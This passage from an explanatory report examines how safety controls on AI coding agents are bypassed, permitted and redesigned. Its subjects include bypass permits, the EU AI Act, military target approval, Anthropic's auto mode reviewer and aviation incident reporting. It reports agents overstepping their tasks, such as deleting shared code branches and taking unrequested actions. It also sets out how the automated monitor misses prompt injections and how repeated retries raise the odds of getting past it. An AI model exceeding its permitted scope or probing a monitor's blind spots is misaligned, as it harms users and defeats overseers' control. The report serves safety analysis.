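Suppose a company's automated reviewer blocks mass deletion in cloud storage. A team needs to delete 400 expired test environments (temporary copies of its software), but the reviewer keeps blocking the job because it can't distinguish them from live environments. A developer might switch to bypass mode, which would turn off every other check too. The permit below, with invented names and figures, suspends only the mass-deletion block, and only for this job.

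| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control suspended | The reviewer's block on mass deletion, for one agent session |
| Scope | The 400 environments on the attached list |
| Reason | The reviewer has blocked this job three times |
| Alternative considered | Deletion by hand, at two minutes each, would take over 13 hours |
| Requested by | Priya Nair, data engineer |
| Authorised by | Tomas Weber, platform lead, who is not on the project and has checked the list |
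| Start and expiry | Tuesday, 14:00 to 16:00; the software restores the block automatically |
| Substitute safeguards | A login that reaches only the test account; a backup from which Nair has restored one environment as a trial |
| Controls that stay on | The sandbox, all other prompts and blocks, and Nair's ability to stop the agent |
| Stop early if | The agent requests another login or tries to delete anything not on the list |
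| People told | Everyone who uses the test account |
| Record | This permit, linked to the agent's log |
| Check afterwards | Weber has the agent attempt a mass deletion of dummy files, which the reviewer must block |

The substitute safeguards largely determine whether the permit is safe. If s is the share of dangerous actions that the substitute stops, the harm formula becomes:

extra harm from a permitted bypass = n × b × (c − s) × h

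Suppose 4 of the 400 environments on the list are live. At the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer would stop about 3.6 of those deletions and a person approving each one would stop about 0.5, so relying on the person would let through about three more. A login that can't reach the live account would stop all four, making this job safer than it would be with the reviewer alone. This assumes the login's limits work, so Nair should try to open a live environment with it before the agent starts.

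The software has to enforce the permit's expiry. If Nair must remember to switch the block back on, the permit depends on good intentions, as the temporary change on Guam did.

Permits take time, so they suit rare suspensions with serious consequences. If a permit takes two people ten minutes each and a team needs 40 a day, the team spends over 13 working hours a day on permits. For common jobs, a deployer can copy the minimum equipment list and approve the conditions in advance. For example, any overnight job might run without prompts if it stays in a container with no live passwords and ends by 7 a.m. For emergencies, the deployer can do as hospitals do and let an engineer take a reversible action at once while the system alerts a colleague.

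Authorisers can also become as careless as people answering permission prompts. The deployer can test for this by occasionally submitting a request with an obvious fault, such as reliance on an untested backup.

### What the EU AI Act requires

A permit records who agreed to a bypass but doesn't determine who is responsible if the bypass causes harm. The European Union's AI Act divides some of that responsibility between the system's deployer and its provider. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices.

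These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay.

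Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act sets no minimum catch rate for this oversight.

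Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists the same triggers in a summary for deployers. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements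 or alters the system's intended purpose. The original provider must generally cooperate with the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

A company might use an AI system to rank job applicants, where the provider designed the system so that a recruiter must open each application before confirming a rejection. If the company adjusts the ranking within limits the provider allows, it customises the control and remains a deployer. If it adds a second recruiter's review, it extends the control and normally remains a deployer. But if it installs a script that confirms rejections automatically, it removes the oversight the provider's assessment relied on. That looks like a substantial modification, and the company would probably become the provider.

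Recruiters who open each application for a second and click "confirm" haven't modified anything, so Article 25 doesn't apply, although the applicants are hardly better off than with the script. The company may still have failed in its duties under Article 26 if it gave the recruiters 600 applications a day, because they lacked the support needed to oversee the system. No court has yet decided such a case under these articles.

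The Act does little to assign responsibility for most coding agents, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use. Contracts, employment law and negligence law then determine who pays. However, a company that uses a general coding agent to rank applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the agent's code.

### The moral crumple zone

Legal duties don't always determine who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a recurring pattern in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

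Elish's main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that public accounts of both accidents focused on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the designs that made those mistakes likely.

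The operators did make mistakes, and the idea becomes an excuse if it clears everyone who works with a machine. The French investigators also named poor training and confusing cockpit indications, so the pattern describes public blame better than it describes their findings. Two famous accidents also can't show how common the pattern is. To apply the idea fairly, an investigator has to establish what the person knew, how much time they had, whether they could refuse, and who decided those things.

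### Approving military targets

Military target approval is a severe test of conditional bypasses, because one person's approval can lead directly to deaths. The EU AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

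Like a bypass permit, the directive names who must approve and who can make an exception. But it sets no minimum time or level of information for a decision, because what is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. Because it governs weapons, it is also less relevant to software that only suggests targets to a person, who then orders a strike with an ordinary bomb.

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into software of the second kind. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and called his role a "stamp of approval". According to the officers, the main check was that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that about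 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict mainly over practice, which often differs from written procedure. Rules can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it.

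Later reporting supports part of the officers' account. In December 2024, *The New York Times* interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported that Israel had loosened its rules on the first day of the war and adopted an unproven way of finding targets that relied heavily on AI. The pace of strikes made it harder to confirm that targets were legitimate. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law. The investigation did not establish how many seconds officers typically spent on a name.

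If the officers' figures are right, the 20-second check could hardly have worked. About 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly, and confirming that a target is male doesn't show whether he is the right man. Reviewing every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, while spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or about 60 officers working ten hours a day for a month. An army could find 60 officers, so the short reviews would have been largely the result of a decision about staffing and pace, which commanders control rather than junior officers.

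This matches the conditions for a moral crumple zone, but Elish's concept also predicts that the approving officer will take the blame, which the reporting doesn't show. A nominal human check can instead let the officer blame the machine and the commander blame the officer, with nobody held responsible for the death. The pressure doesn't fully excuse the officers either, because someone who knows that one in ten names is wrong, and that the check can't find the errors, has a reason to object even if objecting is difficult.

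A deployer can avoid both outcomes by assigning responsibility before a control changes, according to what each person can prevent. In the permit above, the company is responsible for making sure the restricted login works and for giving Weber enough time to check the list. Weber is responsible for checking it, and Nair for stopping the agent if it strays. The lab is responsible for making sure the reviewer and the stop function behave as it has documented. If Weber has two minutes to check 400 names without descriptions, he would be taking the blame by signing for a loss he has no means of preventing. He should refuse to sign, and the company should make sure he can refuse without penalty.

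## Redesigning a control around observed use

Permits take too long for a control that people bypass every day, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts. A better approach is to change the control so that people have less reason to bypass it.

Anthropic's auto mode is a well-documented example. In early 2026, Claude Code users who were tired of permission prompts could either put effort into setting up a sandbox or switch to bypass mode. Anthropic had also logged incidents in which its own agents overstepped, for instance by deleting shared code branches after misreading an instruction. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode in March as a trial for one subscription plan. It described auto mode as safer than bypass mode but still recommended using it in isolated environments. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the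 default on most plans in August and on every plan by 12 November, except for scripted runs and organisations that use Claude Code's settings for American health privacy rules.

### How auto mode decides

When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code works through a fixed order, which Anthropic describes in its current documentation:

1. Claude Code applies the user's and deployer's own rules. A refusal blocks the action, and a narrow allow-rule, such as one for the test command, lets it run.
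2. It allows most actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder. Edits to protected files, such as the agent's own settings, still need review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and the starting of subagents.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

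Ordinary edits skip review because each review adds a delay and developers can usually undo an edit from a saved version.

Auto mode sets aside the broad allow-rules that many users had written to avoid prompts. If these rules had stayed in force, the first step would have let through the commands most able to cause damage without sending them to the reviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to set aside is bound to be incomplete.

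The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve a bad action. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, so instructions hidden in them can't reach it directly. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and these contents, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of overstepping. A version without the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

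Because of this restriction, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that tries to cancel job 4812 found that number in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. Anthropic has since added some facts that Claude Code checks for itself, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

The review has two stages. The first gives a yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through the same material, but only if the first flagged the action, so most harmless actions pass quickly.

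A separate check screens files, web pages and other outside results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if one looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. To succeed, a prompt injection has to influence the agent despite any warning, and the resulting action must also pass a reviewer that hasn't read the planted text.

Users can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but they have to name the specific danger, such as the branch the agent may overwrite. The permission normally covers one action. Auto mode's rules never allow the reviewer to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, a user must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Deployers can add other actions that the reviewer may never approve.

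Users can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The reviewer treats this as a reason to block, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written refusal rule for any prohibition that must stay in force.

After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, the system returns to asking the user for permission, but only until the user approves the waiting action. In March, scripted runs with no user to ask ended at this limit. Now the agent continues without running the blocked action, so the limit gives less protection when nobody is watching.

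### What the error rates represent

The reviewer's low rate of false blocks in Anthropic's March tests is the result of both stages together. The first stage alone blocked far more harmless actions but missed fewer dangerous ones:

| Test set | What it represents | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | Everyday work | 8.5% false blocks | 0.4% false blocks |
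| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | Mistakes by an agent trying to help | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Leaks, many of them disguised | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage makes the reviewer less disruptive by removing about 810 false blocks for every 10,000 harmless actions. However, on the 52 real cases, it let through about five more dangerous actions than the first stage alone. OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off when it built an automated code reviewer, because it expected users to bypass one that was slow or noisy.

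In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. It shared one set of attacks with Anthropic and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo retested it on the withheld set. The reviewer now caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

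If the unseen set also started at 12 per cent, those changes would bring it to about 7.8 per cent. That is close to the combined figure, so the improvement doesn't seem limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7 per cent isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against recent Claude models in bypass mode, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent, and the results are better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness.

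The same test is better evidence for the safeguards in Codex. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent of attempts succeeded in full-access mode and 5.83 per cent with the sandbox and automated reviewer on, a reduction of more than two thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer, so the figures may be out of date.

### When the request is vague

Developers often give an agent a goal without saying exactly what it may access or change. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how automated reviewers handle such requests. It uses the 128 deliberately ambiguous requests from Ji and colleagues' study, but with recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

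The reviewers approved most of the actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed: 13 of 24 in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. They also blocked 10 to 37 per cent of permitted actions. The researchers found no significant evidence that the reviewers could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

The main cause was missing information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action was not in the request or in anything else the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of project tickets without telling it to leave colleagues' files alone. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying whose property the agent could change and in which environment, then had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

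| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 8 per cent miss rate comes from two misses in 24 actions, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 27 per cent. The added sentences came from the answer key, so all of them were correct and complete, which real users' instructions won't always be.

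A stronger reviewing model did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more cases with it. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks in the prompt injection tasks rose from 23 to 134 of 224.

In three rounds of testing on the same 24 actions, the reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16, so a reviewer may approve an action it blocked earlier. This is one reason to limit repeated attempts. If a reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, an agent that tries 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting through. If the agent has to stop after three blocks in a row, the chance is 27 per cent.

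Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. In 384 new runs with the added sentence, no agent proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25 to 94 per cent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 per cent for Codex. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) removed the statement of what the agent was allowed to do, and the share of Claude Code runs with unrequested actions rose from zero to 17.1 per cent. They warn that a test which spells out the limits may show only that the agent can follow them, not that it can work out sensible limits for itself.

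These results expose a weakness in auto mode's design, which encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions whose answers could supply the missing limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review that covers Qu's study, reports that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI took unrequested actions far more often than an agent that asks before continuing. One question at the start of a clean-up job, about whose files the agent may delete, might prevent more harm than dozens of prompts about individual commands. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often an agent would need to interrupt users to ask.

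### Limiting damage, asking less often and undoing mistakes

An automated reviewer tries to catch dangerous actions. Another approach is to reduce h, the term in the harm formula for the average harm when a dangerous action goes ahead.

A sandbox limits an agent's actions without having to judge what the user meant, so a vague request or a persuasive agent can't change the limit. OpenAI built its automated reviewer around the sandbox in Codex after seeing users get round approval prompts in much the same ways as Claude Code users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone without the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. In three of those seven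 cases, the agent stopped to ask the user.

A sandbox takes time to set up, and some tasks can't run inside it. Anthropic points out that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it, so a command may still delete the project folder. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to widen the sandbox for the particular folders they need instead of teaching the reviewer to approve the same requests.

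Another option is to keep permission prompts only for risky actions. By default, the Copilot agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, can run common read-only commands without approval but needs it for deletions, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. OpenAI applies the same idea to network access when its own staff use Codex. The agent can reach expected sites freely, can't reach certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

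Asking only before risky commands interrupts the user less often than asking every time, but it can still mean many interruptions. In two short tests of VS Code, Visual Studio Magazine (2026) counted nine and thirteen stops, including one for each check of a word count. Someone also has to decide in advance which commands are risky, and a harmless-looking command may run a program that deletes files. Microsoft describes its command rules as a convenience, not a security boundary.

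Making an agent's work reversible reduces the harm from its mistakes. If the agent works in a separate copy of the project, the developer can discard a bad result before it affects anyone else. VS Code's agents always run without approval prompts when they work in such a copy, so the user has to review the changes carefully at the end. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to include changes made by commands and outside tools in that review, not just those the editor lists.

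Whether restoring a file undoes the effects of an edit depends on what the file does. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, an agent that couldn't find the usual program for managing stored data sometimes edited the file containing the data instead. Auto mode allowed these edits without review. If a live system acts on such a file immediately, restoring the old version may come too late. Restoring a file also can't take back a password that the agent has sent to another company.

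Developers seem to want these protections together. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. The main products combine them differently:

| Product | Default in November 2026 | Automated reviewer | What happens when the reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode | On | The agent looks for another way; prompts return after repeated blocks |
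| Codex | Sandbox without network access; the user approves exceptions | Optional | The agent finds a safer way or asks; its turn ends after repeated blocks |
| Copilot in VS Code | Prompts for actions not already allowed | Optional | The user decides |

Copilot leaves the decision to the user, who can get past a false alarm with one click. But users may approve what the reviewer flags, as participants in Yan's trial often did. Codex's default sets the firmest limit of the three, but it prompts the user whenever work leaves the sandbox. Claude Code interrupts least, but it depends most on the reviewer unless the user also turns on a sandbox. Its reviewer delays each action it checks and, on some business accounts, raises the cost.

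### Objections to automated review

Anthropic evaluated auto mode, its own product, and published the results while promoting it. The company also chose the tests and paid for at least one of the outside evaluations. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation.

Apollo's unseen attacks partly answer the objection, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the reviewer to fit them. The independent tests by Yang and Ji and their colleagues are less favorable, but they measure vague requests and don't compare the reviewer with people. The claim that auto mode beats manual approval therefore still depends mainly on Anthropic's experiment. The difference it found was large enough to make the general conclusion believable for clearly dangerous commands. The objection is stronger now that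 Anthropic has announced auto mode as the default in most of its other Claude apps, because the published figures cover only Claude Code.

**A blind spot in a shared automated reviewer affects every user at once.** Suppose agents at 1,000 companies propose the same dangerous command. If people review it and catch 13.6 per cent, about 864 companies will run it. A shared automated reviewer will stop the command everywhere if it recognises it, but may let it through at all 1,000 companies if it doesn't. An 89 per cent catch rate across many different commands still means far less harm on average, but the failures will come in clusters. Attackers make this worse because they can look for a blind spot and use it repeatedly.

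Anthropic can also fix a blind spot for everyone at once, as it did after Apollo's tests, whereas nobody can retrain every developer that quickly. But someone has to find the blind spot first. The objection is a good reason to add a different kind of safeguard, but not to return to prompts that people hardly read. A sandbox is the obvious choice because it doesn't depend on the same judgement. Willison similarly wants to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

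People may lose practice at reviewing commands. After repeated blocks, auto mode hands decisions back to users who may not have judged a command for weeks. The pilots of Air France flight 447 had a similar problem when the autopilot disconnected. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Yan's trial lasted long enough to measure such a loss.

Clicking through prompts gave users little practice, though, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. Auto mode also shows people a higher proportion of dangerous commands. In the earlier example of 10,000 commands, about one block in five concerned a dangerous command, compared with one prompt in a thousand. Auto mode is weakest when it returns to prompts after several blocks. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. Users who have learned this may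 assume the next prompt is another false alarm and approve it.

**Approving one workaround may lead users to adopt another.** Rasmussen's account of drift predicts that people will use part of any new safety margin to get more done. If auto mode lets through 1.1 of every ten dangerous commands and people let through 8.6, auto mode will let through as many in total once agents take nearly eight times as many actions. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans submit about 25 per cent more code changes. That is a far smaller increase, but the number of code changes is a poor measure of the number of actions. These users also chose auto mode, so they may already have been more productive.

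Vendors have continued to make it easier to skip prompts. GitHub (2026) made "yolo" an official command in VS Code. Claude Code now has a setting that removes one of the last prompts in bypass mode, which appears before certain very destructive deletions. But GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a way for administrators to forbid automatic approval, and Claude Code has a similar setting. These changes don't show that auto mode caused the newer shortcuts, since people wanted to skip prompts before it existed.

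The share of sessions that start in bypass mode would be a fairer test. If auto mode meets the need that led people to use bypass mode, that share should fall on comparable work. The published figure of 25 per cent predates the August default, so it can't show whether the share has fallen.

The reviewer's rules can also loosen. In March, auto mode blocked the agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch. By November it allowed this by default, though it still checked the contents for secrets and other dangers. The change could be a sensible correction if most of those blocks were false alarms, or it could be the kind of shifting standard that Vaughan described at NASA. To tell which, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful changes the old block stopped and how many of those another check would now catch.

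## Learning from what users build and report

Anthropic saw in its logs that people were avoiding permission prompts, and redesigned the control. Logs contain much less information about the checks that users build for themselves, or the mistakes they catch before anyone is hurt. To learn about these, a lab has to look for home-made checks and give people a safe way to report mistakes.

### Users who build before the manufacturer does

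The management researcher von Hippel (1986) introduced the idea of lead users, who face a need months or years before most of the market does and stand to gain a lot from a solution. They therefore often build one. His earlier studies had found that users developed 82 per cent of the commercial scientific instruments he examined and 63 per cent of the innovations in equipment for making semiconductors and electronic assemblies.

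Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, tested whether a manufacturer could make deliberate use of lead users. Their test case was circuit-board design software, which involved no AI. Of the firms that responded, 23 per cent had built their own software, and one had spent more than 25 person-years on it. Suppliers had told the researchers that few customers would do this because of the cost and expertise required.

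The researchers then invited experts from five lead-user firms to design a better system, using only features that at least one of the firms already had working. They showed ordinary users a description of the result, alongside the best commercial product and a decoy, a system for curved boards that few people would need. If users had liked the decoy as much, their praise for the new design would have been weak evidence of its value. Users strongly preferred the new design.

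That is one case, and people were rating a description rather than using a product. In the study, 87 per cent of lead users had built their own system, compared with 1 per cent of other users, but the researchers had used this trait to sort people into the two groups.

The final step, testing on ordinary users, matters even more for a safety control than for design software. Lead users tend to be experts, and a check that works for someone who knows which commands are dangerous may confuse a newcomer or give them false confidence.

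### Checks that customers have added to AI agents

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, fits the definition of a lead user. His colleagues hated approving prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. According to Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), Zhou began building a hook that sent each of the agent's pending actions to a small AI model. The model approved routine actions, about 90 per cent of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. He shelved the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

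Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether it knew about Zhou's tool, so the account shows that a user anticipated the product, but not that the company learned from him. Zhou's tool asked a person about sensitive actions, whereas auto mode usually blocks the action itself. Nobody has published how many dangerous actions his tool caught. A lab that meets someone like Zhou should ask for both the code and a record of what his colleagues refused on Slack, because those refusals would make excellent test cases.

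Vorwerck describes several other checks that customers have added:

- Nuro's engineers use their settings to refuse the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and everything in it.
- The payroll company Gusto routes the agent's connections to outside tools through an intermediary server, which restricts the tools and inspects the prompts.
- A Gusto engineer leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action himself.
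- Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode never to approve messages to other people.

Zhou has a habit similar to Magnussen's rule. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each comment before the agent sends it. A message goes out under the user's name and can't be taken back once someone has read it, so both men want to see it first. When people at different companies independently add the same check, the lab has a good candidate for a default. It should count how many other users have added the check, then try it with users who haven't.

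Three satisfied customers chosen by the vendor can't show how common these checks are or how often they fail. A homemade hook that looks for certain words can miss a command phrased another way, and its author may never find out. The lab can offer to test a user's hook with its planted dangerous commands, which would help the user and show the lab whether the idea is worth copying.

### Drones that soldiers modify at the front

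Ukrainian units have modified their equipment under far greater pressure than software customers face. Most of their small attack drones have relied on a human pilot and a radio link, with little or no AI. When Russian jamming makes a frequency unusable, technicians in workshops near the front change the radio, antenna or flight software. They tell the manufacturer what worked, often by messaging its engineers directly, and the change can appear in a later batch. The process can take weeks, while conventional military procurement often takes years.

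Some of the changes users make remove safety controls. Commercial drones from the Chinese company DJI broadcast their own position and their pilot's, which helps police and airports deal with stray aircraft. This control was reasonable where its designers expected people to fly, but on a battlefield it can lead the enemy to the pilot, so Ukrainian units have used altered software to hide the broadcast.

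As a result, the drones become less standardised. Two drones of the same model may need different frequencies, spare parts and instructions, so a pilot can't simply borrow one from another unit. A change that suits one unit may interfere with a neighbouring unit's radios, and a home-made detonator can kill the person fitting it.

Fast modification also leaves little time to find out what works. Suppose 30 per cent of a unit's drones reach their targets and a new antenna raises this to 40 per cent. The unit would need about 350 flights with each antenna to distinguish that improvement from luck by the usual statistical standards, and the jamming might change before it finished. A manufacturer that collects results from many units can reach that number sooner if each unit records which version it flew.

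AI labs face a milder form of the same problem. If every team writes its own hooks, a developer who changes teams won't know which checks apply. The lab can reduce this confusion by standardising how each check attaches to the agent and what it records, and still let users decide what it looks for.

### How aviation collects reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had earlier made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United had no way to share that experience with other airlines.

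The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975 and soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021). People have less to fear from reporting to NASA because, unlike the FAA, it can't suspend a pilot's licence. Anyone can submit a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA stamps the strip of the form that identifies the sender, returns it as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It removes details that could identify anyone in the report and passes urgent hazards to the FAA and others. The system's staff include active and retired pilots, and retired controllers and mechanics. As of 2021, the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

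Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding, but it waives the fine or suspension if all these conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person is unqualified.
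3. The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
4. The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names.

The waiver is a poor model for workarounds because it covers only inadvertent violations, and people use workarounds on purpose. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake can qualify, but one who knowingly skips a required check can't. The ban on using the report as evidence still protects the pilot who skipped the check, unless a colleague or a recording reveals the same event.

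As with the public reports of damage by AI agents, the counts aren't rates, because reporting is voluntary and there is no total to divide by. Fewer than 20 per cent of submissions enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. The waiver distorts the counts further, because it is most useful to someone who expects to be caught. Suppose pilots report 20 per cent of altitude errors, which controllers can see on radar, but only 2 per cent of skipped checklists, which nobody outside the cockpit sees. A hundred reports of altitude errors would represent 500 events, and 40 reports of skipped checklists would represent 2,000.

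Reports are better at showing that a hazard exists and how it develops. In *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method*, Kaya used 195 safety reports to study how landing approaches go wrong. A single clear account of a near miss can justify a warning, as the United crew's could have.

### What an equivalent for AI users would need

A developer who has been running an agent without checks, and has narrowly avoided deleting customer data, has reasons not to report it. Their employer may discipline them, and the lab may close their account. The lab also has a commercial interest in how the incident looks. A similar reporting system for AI would therefore need a recipient that neither employs the reporter nor sells the product.

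The reporting scheme would also have to protect deliberate workarounds, or it would exclude the most useful reports. Protection could cover anyone who bypassed a control to get their work done and reported it promptly, but not theft, sabotage or an attempt to conceal damage. To prevent people from using reports to keep bypassing controls without penalty, the deployer could waive the penalty once for each practice and require a bypass permit after that. The FAA's five-year condition limits repeated use of its waiver in a similar way.

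Anonymizing reports would be harder than in aviation, because an agent's log may contain source code, customer records and passwords, and a distinctive file name can identify a company. The recipient could first ask for a short written account and a few standard fields, such as the product version, the active settings and the kind of action, and request log extracts only when necessary. It would need analysts who understand both the software and the work, and labs' agreement to respond to its warnings.

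Deployers can run their own reporting programmes without waiting for a national system. Airlines run internal programmes under *AC 120-66C*, which sets out the FAA's policy of forgoing enforcement when an organisation finds its own violations, discloses them and promptly corrects them. A company could make the same offer to its teams and have someone outside the management line receive the reports.

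As of 2026, several reporting channels exist, but they serve other purposes. People usually post publicly under an account name on GitHub, where Zhong and colleagues found most of their reports of damaged files. The non-profit AI Incident Database relies heavily on press coverage, which seldom covers near misses. A California law that took effect in January 2026 provides for reports of "critical safety incidents" from the public and from developers of the most capable models, but it targets catastrophic risks, not a team that has stopped reading prompts. None of these channels has both an independent recipient and a promise not to punish people for reporting their own workarounds.

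### A safety rule that 97 per cent of crews don't follow

Reports and logs may show that almost everyone breaks a rule, in which case either the rule is wrong or users are wrong to break it. Aviation has a well-studied example.

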